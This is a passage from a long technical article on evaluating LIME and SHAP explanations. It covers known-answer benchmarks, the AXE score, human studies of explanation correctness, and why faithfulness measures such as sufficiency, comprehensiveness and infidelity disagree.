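LIME has hardly changed since these experiments. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists version 0.2.0.1, and DepScope's *lime* page dates the last update to June 2020, ten months before the LEAF paper appeared, so someone who installs LIME today should get the same default settings as users did then.

A change to SHAP affects LEAF's results. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelExplainer has the same default limit on the number of sets as before, so it still has to sample when there are more than 11 features. But since version 0.47.0, it keeps only ten features by default. Previously, it selected features by default only if it had evaluated less than 20% of the possible sets.

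With 30 features, the new default sets 20 contributions to zero and makes the other ten add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. A list of the top eight then leaves out two non-zero contributions instead of as many as 22. LEAF's concordance score would probably rise, although the explanation would contain no more information. With 11 features, SHAP can evaluate every set of features, but the default still drops one feature, so the contributions are no longer exact Shapley values.

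Users can avoid sampling when a table has few features. SHAP has an exact version that works well when fewer than about 15 features differ from the baseline. However, the R package *kernelshap* is exact by default only up to eight features, so it would do some sampling even on LEAF's ten-feature drug data. For tables with more features, researchers are still working on better ways to choose which sets of features to sample, as in *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024).

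### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

Amparore and colleagues' results are most useful for choosing a method for a particular task, and they did not aim to find one that is best in every situation. Someone explaining a random forest with ten features, who wants the same four features on every run, has good reason to choose SHAP. If she wants a surrogate that predicts the forest's decisions for similar people, LEAF's results favour LIME, though she should also check how well a constant prediction would do.

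With 30 features and a neural network, she would have to test both methods on her own model, with the K and software version she plans to use. She could also find that neither is good enough. On the drug data, both methods had very poor local fidelity for the neural network, so choosing the method with the higher score would not have given her a reliable explanation.

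## Can an explanation be checked against a known answer or a human task?

Most scores in LEAF and REVEL depend on how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. They cannot show whether an explanation identifies the features the model relies on, because surrogates with very different weights can produce similar outputs. To test this more directly, researchers have built models whose correct explanation they know in advance, and have tested whether explanations help people with a task. Both kinds of test can expose bad explanations, but even a linear model has more than one correct explanation, and people can do well with a flawed explanation or badly with a perfect one.

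### Where a known answer comes from

The most direct way to know the correct explanation is to write the model by hand. In 2021, Guidotti built classifiers from rules that show which features are behind each decision. Stefanowski (2026) summarises the results in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*: methods that give each feature an importance, as LIME does, missed some of the relevant features and gave wrong weights to others. A high fidelity score therefore did not guarantee a correct explanation. LIME did better against known weights in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*.

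Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object that hand-written classifiers can only test methods that explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. The objection doesn't affect LIME, which is such a method. A bigger worry is that classifiers built from tidy rules may be unlike the models LIME's users want to explain.

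Researchers who train a model on artificial data know which features decided the labels, but not which features the model learned to use. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, gives an example with four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could therefore predict the labels accurately from C and D, and an explanation that correctly named C and D would be marked wrong if it were checked against A and B.

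Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule this out with a data generator. It produces well-separated clusters of points, keeps the features independent within each cluster, and randomly picks which features decide the labels there. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must rely on the intended features. But the guarantee applies to each cluster separately, while LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data is as wide as the whole data set. That neighbourhood would include clusters where different features matter, so LIME could give weight to a feature that is irrelevant in x's cluster and still describe its own neighbourhood correctly.

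Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the answer from the trained model itself. In their tabular test, each of three features can take 101 values from 0 to 1. The importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one level:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with feature j lowered by 0.01)

They trained a neural network to tell whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2)

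Some earlier benchmarks would have used 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as the correct importances for every input. An example shows why using the same values everywhere is wrong for a local explanation. The last column is for a version of LIME that sets switched-off features to zero, gives all eight feature combinations equal weight, and explains a classifier that outputs 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

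| Feature | Value | Weight in the formula | Fall in the sum after one step down | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0028 | 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.0009 | 0.25 |

The first feature has the largest weight in the formula but the smallest effect when it falls by one step, because the sine curve is almost flat near 1. LIME still ranks it first, which is correct for what LIME was set up to measure, since without x₁ the sum can't reach 0.6. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list settings for LIME that replace missing features with zero, so their test may give LIME a lower score because LIME and the answer key measure different things. Such mismatches could explain some of the significant limitations they report in the nine methods they tested.

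Another drawback of changing one feature at a time is that it would give both patches in the earlier wolf example an importance of zero, because removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. If the network is almost certain of its answer, a small change to any one feature hardly changes the output, so the importance scores in the answer key are all close to zero.

### Three right answers for one linear model

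One might expect the dispute to disappear for a linear model, which anyone can read off the page. Suppose a bank scores applicants by

f = 0.10 · income + 0.04 · years at address − 0.05 · existing debts

with income in units of 10,000. An applicant has a score of 0.45, while a person with average values would have 0.61.

| | Income | Years at address | Existing debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3 | 10 | 5 |
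| Average | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Weight | **0.10** | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Weight × value | 0.30 | **0.40** | −0.25 |
| Weight × departure from the average | 0 | 0.04 | **−0.20** |

Each of the last three rows is a correct explanation, and each puts a different feature first. The weights show how much one more unit of each feature would change the score. Multiplying the weights by her values shows how much each feature contributes to her score, and most of the score comes from her ten years at the same address. She scored less than the average person because of her debts. Her income made no difference to that gap because it is exactly average.

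All three also depend on arbitrary choices. The weight depends on the unit. If the bank records income in thousands, income's weight falls to 0.01 and income drops from first place to last. The weight times the value doesn't depend on the unit, but it depends on where zero is. If the bank stores the year she moved in, 2016, instead of the number of years, that feature contributes −0.04 · 2016 = −80.64, and a larger constant makes up the difference. The third version avoids both problems but depends on which group of people is used to calculate the average.

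For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues settled the matter by taking the model's coefficients as the right answer. They explained 1,000 test cases per data set. Two of the data sets are HELOC, on home-equity credit, and Adult Income, and the table shows each method's feature agreement with the coefficients:

| Method | HELOC | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.363 |
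| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.359 |
| Random weights | 0.149 | 0.188 |

On these figures, SHAP is only a little better than chance. But SHAP measures departures from a baseline, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so neither is designed to recover the coefficients. For the loan applicant above, a flawless SHAP explanation would rank debts first while the answer key would rank income first, so feature agreement on the top feature would be zero. Agarwal and colleagues present such results as a way to identify existing methods' limitations, but the results are better evidence of which methods return something close to a coefficient.

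A method's score also depends on which version is tested. Integrated Gradients scored 1.000 on both data sets, although its usual form multiplies the average slope by the departure from a baseline, which should have put its score near that of Gradient × Input. The benchmark evidently left out the multiplication. LIME's high score also conflicts with the results of Han and colleagues, who found that LIME recovered each weight times the feature's value for a linear regression. They had switched features to zero, while Agarwal and colleagues probably varied the raw values. LIME can therefore pass or fail the same test on the same model, depending on how it samples neighbouring points.

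### Scoring explanations by what they predict

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three principles for measuring the quality of an explanation without comparing it to a known correct one. The measure should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes (local contextualization) or when the model changes (model relativism). The score should also depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs (on-manifold evaluation).

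They argue that a comparison with coefficients violates the first two. The coefficients are the same for every input, so the comparison favors a single global explanation. Measures such as feature agreement also use only ranks and signs, so an explanation gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. The second complaint is fair, but a measure that compared the sizes of the weights would avoid it. The first seems weaker, because the slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere, so anyone who wants slopes should get the same answer for every input.

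Their own measure is AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It rests on the idea that the important features should be the ones that best predict the model's output. For each input, AXE

- takes the n features with the largest weights, ignoring their signs;
- finds the k cases in the data that are most similar to the input in those features alone;
- predicts the model's label for the input from the model's labels for those k cases.

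If an explanation for a refused applicant ranks debts as most important, AXE finds the people whose debts are closest to hers and checks whether the model refused most of them too. The score is the share of inputs for which the neighbours' majority outcome matches the model's output. The published procedure does not exclude the input from its own neighbours. With only one neighbour (k = 1), nearly every explanation would then get a perfect score, so the experiments presumably excluded the input.

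Rawal and colleagues illustrate the score with one diabetes prediction by a neural network, using n = 4 and k = 5. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These values appear to be the shares of the five neighbours with the right label, in which case SHAP and LIME differ by two patients.

The main experiment by Rawal and colleagues used an attack on LIME and SHAP that Slack and colleagues had published in 2019. The attack exploits the unrealistic neighbours that both methods create. A biased model uses a protected attribute, such as race or gender, to make decisions about real people, but switches to a harmless feature, the foil, when it detects an artificial input. LIME tests the model mostly on artificial inputs, so it reports the foil. Rawal and colleagues applied the attack to ten models across three data sets on credit and crime, and wrote explanations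 by hand that put either the protected attribute or a foil first. AXE gave the explanations that put the protected attribute first scores between 0.955 and 1.000, and those that put a foil first scores between 0.680 and 0.765. It ranked them correctly for all ten models, while two measures based on altering the inputs failed for three and seven models respectively.

That is an advantage over the two older measures, but the test was easy for AXE. Each model used a single feature for real inputs, and the explanation only had to name it. A feature that alone decides the output also predicts it almost perfectly, so no foil could do better. The result is weaker evidence about models that combine twenty features, and because the explanations were written by hand, the test doesn't show how often LIME would produce a good one.

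### What AXE takes for granted

AXE doesn't use known correct explanations, but it does assume a definition of importance, as the earlier loan model shows. For the applicant earning 70,000, LIME ranked address first and SHAP ranked income first, and each ranking was correct for the question its method addresses. With n = 1, AXE tests SHAP's ranking by comparing her with people of similar income, all of whom the bank approves. It tests LIME's ranking by comparing her with people who have also spent three years at one address, of whom the bank approves only those earning more than 38,000. SHAP's ranking therefore does better. AXE's definition of importance corresponds roughly to the question "what do people with the same outcome have in common?", which is different from the question of how an applicant could raise her score.

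Because AXE ignores signs, it rates an explanation in which higher debts raise the score the same as one in which they lower it. Like a fidelity test on realistic neighbours, it also can't identify which of two perfectly correlated features the model uses. This second limitation results from the same choice that protects AXE from the attack.

The score also has to be compared with what an uninformative explanation would get. Rawal and colleagues expect that to be about 0.5, but if a model approves 90% of applicants, an irrelevant feature would score about 0.89 with five neighbours, because most of anyone's neighbours will have been approved.

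Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to a different problem in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a follow-up for a January 2026 workshop. They argue that explanations should reveal differences between the models in a Rashomon set, which make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. A developer could then avoid, for example, the model that relies on race. The follow-up repeats the results of the ten-model experiment and adds an argument against answer keys. If one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and a similar model has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, any explanation would get the same rank-based scores for both, even though the relative importance of the features differs between the models.

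AXE can meet this aim only in part, because it uses only a model's predictions on the data. If two models agree on every case, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, even if one uses income and the other uses a feature perfectly correlated with income. Rawal and colleagues regard this as correct when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. But they also want explanations to reveal different mechanisms behind similar predictions, and AXE can't give an explanation a higher score for doing so when the predictions are identical.

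### Three levels of testing with people

AXE bases its idea of a good explanation on studies in which people try to predict what a model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such a study application-grounded if experts do their real work and human-grounded if lay people do a simpler task. Studies with experts are the closest to practice but the hardest to arrange. The third level in their classification, functionally grounded evaluation, needs only a formula, and every measure in LEAF and REVEL is of this kind. Stefanowski notes that this level dominates the literature.

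In a human-grounded study, researchers can ask people which explanation they like or test what they can do with it, and the two approaches may give different results. Stefanowski describes a preference survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photographs. The ProtoPNet method won overall, but respondents with no experience of explanation methods preferred ACE. Such a survey can show which explanations people find convincing, but not whether they understood the classifier.

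Forward simulation tests how well people can predict a model's output when they see an input with its explanation. Hase and Bansal ran an early study of this kind in 2020, using LIME and four other methods on text and tabular data. The explanations clearly helped in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

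Studies like these compare whole methods, which differ in appearance and complexity as well as in correctness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results therefore can't be attributed to correctness alone. Other experiments did vary correctness, but only between right and plainly wrong explanations, and they measured how well people and the AI performed together.

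### Two hundred people and a displaced heatmap

Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of the explanations by degrees and kept everything else the same. Each curve had 200 points and combined a random walk with a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B). The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily tell which one determined the class. A coloured band, made to look like a feature attribution, marked the relevant stretch of the curve.

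Baer and colleagues used no model or explanation method. Their "AI" always followed the rule, and they made the heatmaps themselves, which let them set correctness exactly by sliding the band sideways until 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true stretch. The results therefore apply to an ideal version of the explanations LIME is meant to produce, and LIME's errors may look different.

The researchers recruited 200 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online panel. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and each was randomly assigned to one level of correctness. Participants first predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. The main result comes from this second set, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

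| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, which includes both no effect and about three extra mistakes in 20. The loss of 0.081 between 85% and 70% was significant. Accuracy did not detectably change between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 0.10 or more.

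They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. A simpler explanation for the flat part of the curve is that accuracy could hardly fall any further, since at 70% correctness the average was already only 0.044 above guessing. Scores at the lowest level also varied about as much as guesses would, with a standard deviation of 0.125, compared with 0.11 for pure guessing on 20 curves. In an easier task, the step from 70% to 55% might well have reduced accuracy.

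The averages also combine two very different groups. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of the curves right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap at all.

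Even the 23 people who did well could not always say what they had learned. Twelve described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues note that an abstract curve is hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have understood more than they wrote. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole was barely distinguishable from people guessing. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed. These ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

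### Useful but wrong, correct but useless

A faithful explanation can fail to help, as it did for the 28 participants who fell short of 80% with a perfect heatmap. The heatmap marked where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. Twenty-three people across the four groups described only the coloured band, not the curve beneath it. A list of LIME weights is similarly incomplete for a reader who doesn't know what the weights compare, and who may mistake the binned feature's negative weight for a slope.

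People can also do well with explanations that are partly wrong. At 85% correctness, at least eight participants scored 80% or more, although part of every heatmap they saw was in the wrong place. In a more extreme case, an explainer could colour every feature green when the bank approves a loan and red when it refuses. Anyone could then predict the decisions perfectly from the colours, which contain no information about the features. Baer and colleagues prevented this by making the position of the band independent of the class. A simulation study without such a safeguard could give a high score to an explainer that only reveals the decision.

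Usefulness also depends on the task. The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so a correct account of its reasoning was also a correct account of the curves. A real model can be wrong, so a correct account of its reasoning may not be a correct account of its subject. Someone who learns that the wolf classifier responds to snow can predict its answers better, but will not get better at recognising wolves.

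An unfaithful explanation may even be easier to use than a faithful one for predicting a model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model uses postcode, and almost everyone in the wealthy postcodes has a high income. A reader who wrongly believes that the model uses income will predict most decisions correctly, but will be wrong about high earners who live in poor postcodes. A simulation test will catch the mistake only if the researcher includes enough of these applicants.

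## Why do measures of faithfulness disagree?

When researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against and no people to test, they usually judge an explanation by changing the input and seeing how the model's output responds. They have proposed many such measures of faithfulness, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sometimes they disagree because one measure is poor. But a list of weights can also be read as several different claims about the model, and each measure may test a different one.

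### What the main measures compute

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, introduced infidelity, which measures how badly the weights predict the effect of a change to the input. If φ is the list of weights and I is the change subtracted from x, then

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ·I is the fall in output that the weights predict, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall. A score of 0 is perfect. The measure is closely related to local fidelity, because it equals the average squared error of a linear surrogate that must equal f at x.

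The best weights depend on which changes the evaluator chooses to average over. In the earlier model f = x₁ · x₂ with both features at 1, switching off one feature at a time always lowers the output by 1, so the best weights are 1 and 1. If the evaluator instead uses all four combinations of the features equally often, the best weights are 0.67 and 0.67. LIME's weights for the same four combinations were 0.5 and 0.5, because its surrogate doesn't have to match f at the input. Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of change. The evaluator's choice can therefore favour one method over another, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiments.

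Two other measures come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled data sets in which people had marked the snippets of text that support each answer. Such a snippet is called a rationale. Let R be a rationale, or any other set of features, and let f be the probability of the class that the model predicts for x. The two measures are

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

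comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the model does almost as well without the rest of the text, and high comprehensiveness, because the model does badly without the rationale. An evaluator can apply both measures to LIME by taking the k features with the largest weights as the rationale R.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use the word "sufficiency" for something else. They do not alter the input. They compare it with other inputs that occur in practice, and define two probabilities:

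- **Consistency:** the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same predicted label.
- **Sufficiency:** the chance that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same predicted label, even if its own explanation is different.

In their example, a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Sufficiency is the share of all zebra photographs that the model labels "savannah", including any whose explanation is instead "contains a baobab tree".

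The two kinds of sufficiency can give opposite results. Suppose a model gives a high score only when an image contains both a zebra and grass, and every real photograph of a zebra also contains grass. The explanation "contains a zebra" is then perfect by Dasgupta and colleagues' measure but poor by DeYoung and colleagues' measure, because the model's score falls when the zebra is on a blank background without grass. Reporting only "sufficiency" is therefore ambiguous.

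Dasgupta and colleagues proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a constant, so two inputs with the same contributions have the same output and the same label. This result holds only when the explanation lists every contribution. Consistency is also a weak test of an explanation, since a method that only returned the predicted label would pass it.

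LIME is not perfectly consistent. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example refuses an applicant earning 37,900 and approves one earning 38,100, and both incomes fall in the same bin. With the same random seed, the reference code draws the same neighbours for both, apart from the applicants themselves, so LIME gives the two applicants almost identical weights although the decisions differ. Dasgupta and colleagues did not apply their sufficiency measure to LIME, because a list of weights alone does not specify which other inputs it applies to.

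### A short review and two opposite rankings

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a recipe review is positive, and the review is "Good, not hard". Its outputs for the review and some shortened versions are:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| good, not, hard | 0.9 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not, hard | 0.9 |
| hard | 0.5 |
| good, not | 0.4 |

One explanation names "good" as the important word and another names "hard". DeYoung and colleagues' measures rank them as follows:

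| Explanation | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 − 0.9 = **0** | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| hard | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.4 = **0.5** |

Sufficiency ranks "good" higher, and comprehensiveness ranks "hard" higher. Both results are correct. The word "good" is enough for a positive prediction, but the model still predicts positive without it because "not hard" is also enough. The word "hard" is not enough by itself, but removing it leaves "good, not", and the output drops.

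The measures disagree here because the words interact. If f were a sum of one contribution per word, sufficiency would be the total contribution of the words outside R, and comprehensiveness would be the total contribution of the words inside it. The two scores would always add up to the same number, so whichever explanation did better on one would also do better on the other. In the review, however, they add up to 0 for "good" and 0.9 for "hard". More computation would not remove the disagreement, because neither measure involves any sampling here.

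Infidelity can disagree with sufficiency and comprehensiveness even when f is a plain sum, because it depends on the sizes of the weights, while they depend only on which features are selected. Suppose two features contribute 0.5 and 0.3. One explanation gives them weights of 0.10 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.40 and 0.41. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, infidelity is 0.111 for the first explanation and 0.011 for the second, so the second scores better. With k = 1, the first scores better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because only the first ranks the feature with the larger contribution highest.

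In the review, adding "not" to "good" lowers the output, and a reader might suspect that disagreement requires a model this erratic. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that it does not. They constructed a model with four on-off features whose output never falls when a feature is added, and compared three explanations of one prediction. Scaled so that the output with all four features is 1, their results are:

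| Weights | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation scores better on one measure. Each weight in the top row equals the fall in output when only that feature is removed, so the infidelity of these weights is 0. But with only features 1 and 2 present, the output is just 0.05.

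### How often do the measures disagree in practice?

Constructed examples show that measures can disagree, but not how often they do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested measures on a network that classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with 86% accuracy. They used four methods that give every pixel a relevance score, including a version of SHAP but not LIME. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network.

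They examined three scores. For two of them, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one after another and averaged the fall in the network's output. One started with the most relevant pixels, so a large fall was good, and the other with the least relevant, so a small fall was good. The third was the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the fall in output when only that pixel changed.

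The ranking of the methods depended on the order in which pixels were replaced. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, either Gradient × Input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on whether the replacements were the average colour or random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was one of the two best methods and Gradient × Input ranked last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that replacing an edge with the average colour changes its contrast but does not erase it, and that the flat areas an edge detector ranks lowest contain little information.

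They also checked whether each score ranked the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. For this they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether raters agree:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every picture, and 0 means it is random. The highest value was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. But α treats the pictures as raters of the same thing, so it would be low even with a perfect measure if SHAP really were more faithful for frogs and another method for ships. Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores varied with the class of picture.

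The correlations between measures also need careful reading. For SHAP, the scores from the two orders of removal had a correlation of 0.77 across pictures. This means the measures tended to disagree, because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other. The network's confidence probably falls on some pictures whichever pixels change. Even with the order of removal fixed, scores using average and random fill colours had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77.

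Tomsett and colleagues presented their results as an illustration from one network, not as a general finding. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, worked on a larger scale. They applied 13 explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to four models that classify documents, label words on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. They then calculated how closely the faithfulness measures agreed in ranking the methods across eight data sets:

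| Measure | Agreement with the other faithfulness measures |
|---|---|
| Two measures of the fall in output as features are removed in order, sufficiency, and two correlations between weights and changes in output | strong with one another |
| Sensitivity-N, which also compares the weights of removed features with the change in output | moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | weak, and with only one other measure |
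| Infidelity | none |
| Monotonicity | none |

This is more agreement than Tomsett and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Saifullah and colleagues averaged the scores over each data set before ranking the methods, which removes much of the variation between individual inputs. Their result is therefore much more reassuring for someone choosing a method for a whole data set than for someone checking one explanation.

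The measures that agreed also hid the same groups of features and replaced them with the same baseline values. The explanation methods used these groups and baselines too, which probably helped Occlusion, the method rated most faithful overall. Occlusion hides parts of the input and records the change in output, and most of the measures do nearly the same.

LIME was not among the four most faithful methods on average, but Saifullah and colleagues gave it only 200 samples, which left it little chance of ranking higher. In their timing tests, one of the data sets of forms had about 179 words per document. Each word had separate features for its text, order and position on the page, for a total of 537 features before counting the image. A regression cannot determine 537 weights from 200 outputs without relying on the penalty, so LIME's rank may reflect the sample size more than the method.

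In a smaller study, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) ran checks similar to those of Tomsett and colleagues on eight measures, using data on wine quality and handwritten digits. Most of the measures ranked methods consistently from one input to the next, more so than in the earlier study. But the explanations attribute the model's uncertainty, rather than its prediction, to the input features, and only some of the eight measures concern faithfulness.

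### Different questions or faulty instruments?

One response to these results is to test the measures themselves. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying "reliable estimators" of explanation quality. The word "estimator" suggests that the measures all estimate the same quantity, some more accurately than others, as two thermometers might give different readings of one temperature. On this view, disagreement is a sign of measurement error, and the remedy is to find the most accurate measure.

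Shanklin and colleagues take a different view. They hold that the word "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, and that each measure fills them in differently. A measure has to specify

- which altered inputs to compare with x;
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- how to combine the results into one score.

They rewrote eight existing measures in this form, and six of them show how much the choices vary:

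| Measure | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x with a random change | the output changes by as much as the weights predict | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random set of features replaced | the output falls more when the replaced features have more total weight | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale | the output falls | one comparison |
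| Area over the perturbation curve | x without its top features, removing more at each step | the output falls | average |
| Sufficiency | x with only the rationale | the output stays high | one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | x with the features outside the top k altered | the output does not change | average |

Even similar measures can conflict. Suppose the model's output rises from 0.7 to 0.9 when only the top features remain. The rise improves the explanation's sufficiency score, but the prediction gap counts it as an error of 0.2.

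One of Shanklin and colleagues' two arguments is that their scheme reproduces the ranking of every original measure exactly, so the measures differ in the quantity they define and not in how well they compute it. This is not very convincing, because someone could also write exact formulas for a mercury thermometer and an electronic one, even though both are meant to measure temperature.

Their other argument is stronger. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of weights alone does not. The list could be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the features that matter. The recipe review supports this argument, because "good" is a correct answer to "which word is enough?" but "hard" is a better answer to "which word does the model need?"

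Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the measures share one standard of accuracy, the model's behaviour. This follows partly from their scheme, which admits only measures that use the model's outputs at x and at the altered inputs, and excludes tests that retrain the model. Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the model's internal computation would reject this standard.

Several checks could show which view fits a particular disagreement. A disagreement caused by measurement error should shrink as the evaluator takes more samples or finds better ways to remove a feature, while one that arises because the measures test different properties should remain. If sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two explanations differently on a model whose output is a plain sum, with the same method of removing features, the procedure must be wrong. With a model written by hand, the evaluator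 can check whether each measure gives the correct result for the property it is meant to test, as both do for the recipe review.

By these checks, each view is right about some of the evidence. Saifullah and colleagues judged monotonicity and infidelity unreliable in their setting, and the scores support that judgment. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was 0 for most explanations because slight noise is enough to break a monotonic curve. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention. A measure that can hardly distinguish between explanations has failed, whatever it is meant to measure. A lack of correlation with other measures would not prove this, because a good measure of a different quantity might not correlate with them either. However, the version of infidelity they used added noise to the inputs instead of replacing features with baselines,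 so its failure does not show that every version would fail.

The fill colours in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify. If the evaluator wants to know what happens when a pixel's information is removed, average and random colours are both imperfect ways to remove it, and the difference between their results is error. But if the evaluator wants to know how the network responds to the average colour itself, a test with random colours measures something else. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices could be classified either way. They expect the purpose of the explanation to settle some of them, and use notices of credit refusal as their test case.

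### What the impossibility theorem covers

Some researchers cite a mathematical result as proof that disagreement is inevitable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved something narrower. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the contributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's contribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

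SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The task is to find out how the model's output changes when one feature moves within a set distance of its value in x. For example, a user may want to know whether raising her income slightly would raise her score.

The earlier loan model shows why such methods can fail at this task. The applicant earns 70,000, the baseline income is 30,000, and the income term stops rising at 50,000. Compare that term with two others that have the same values at 30,000 and 70,000:

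| Income term | At 30,000 | At 50,000 | At 70,000 | Effect of a small rise from 70,000 | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.20 |
| Steady rise | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | higher score | 0.20 |
| Rise and fall | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | lower score | 0.20 |

The rest of the model is a separate term, so any complete and linear method has to give income a contribution of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in all three cases. Someone who sees only this number cannot tell whether more income would help, hurt or do nothing.

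The theorem generalises the example to a user who uses only the contribution to decide whether a model has local behaviour A or B. If the method is complete and linear, the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with behaviour A and their lowest chance over all models with behaviour B add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any contribution, because the model's behaviour far from x can make up the difference.

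The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that follow the behaviour in question near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but a model known to be linear does not. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, so SHAP may still do well on the models people actually train.

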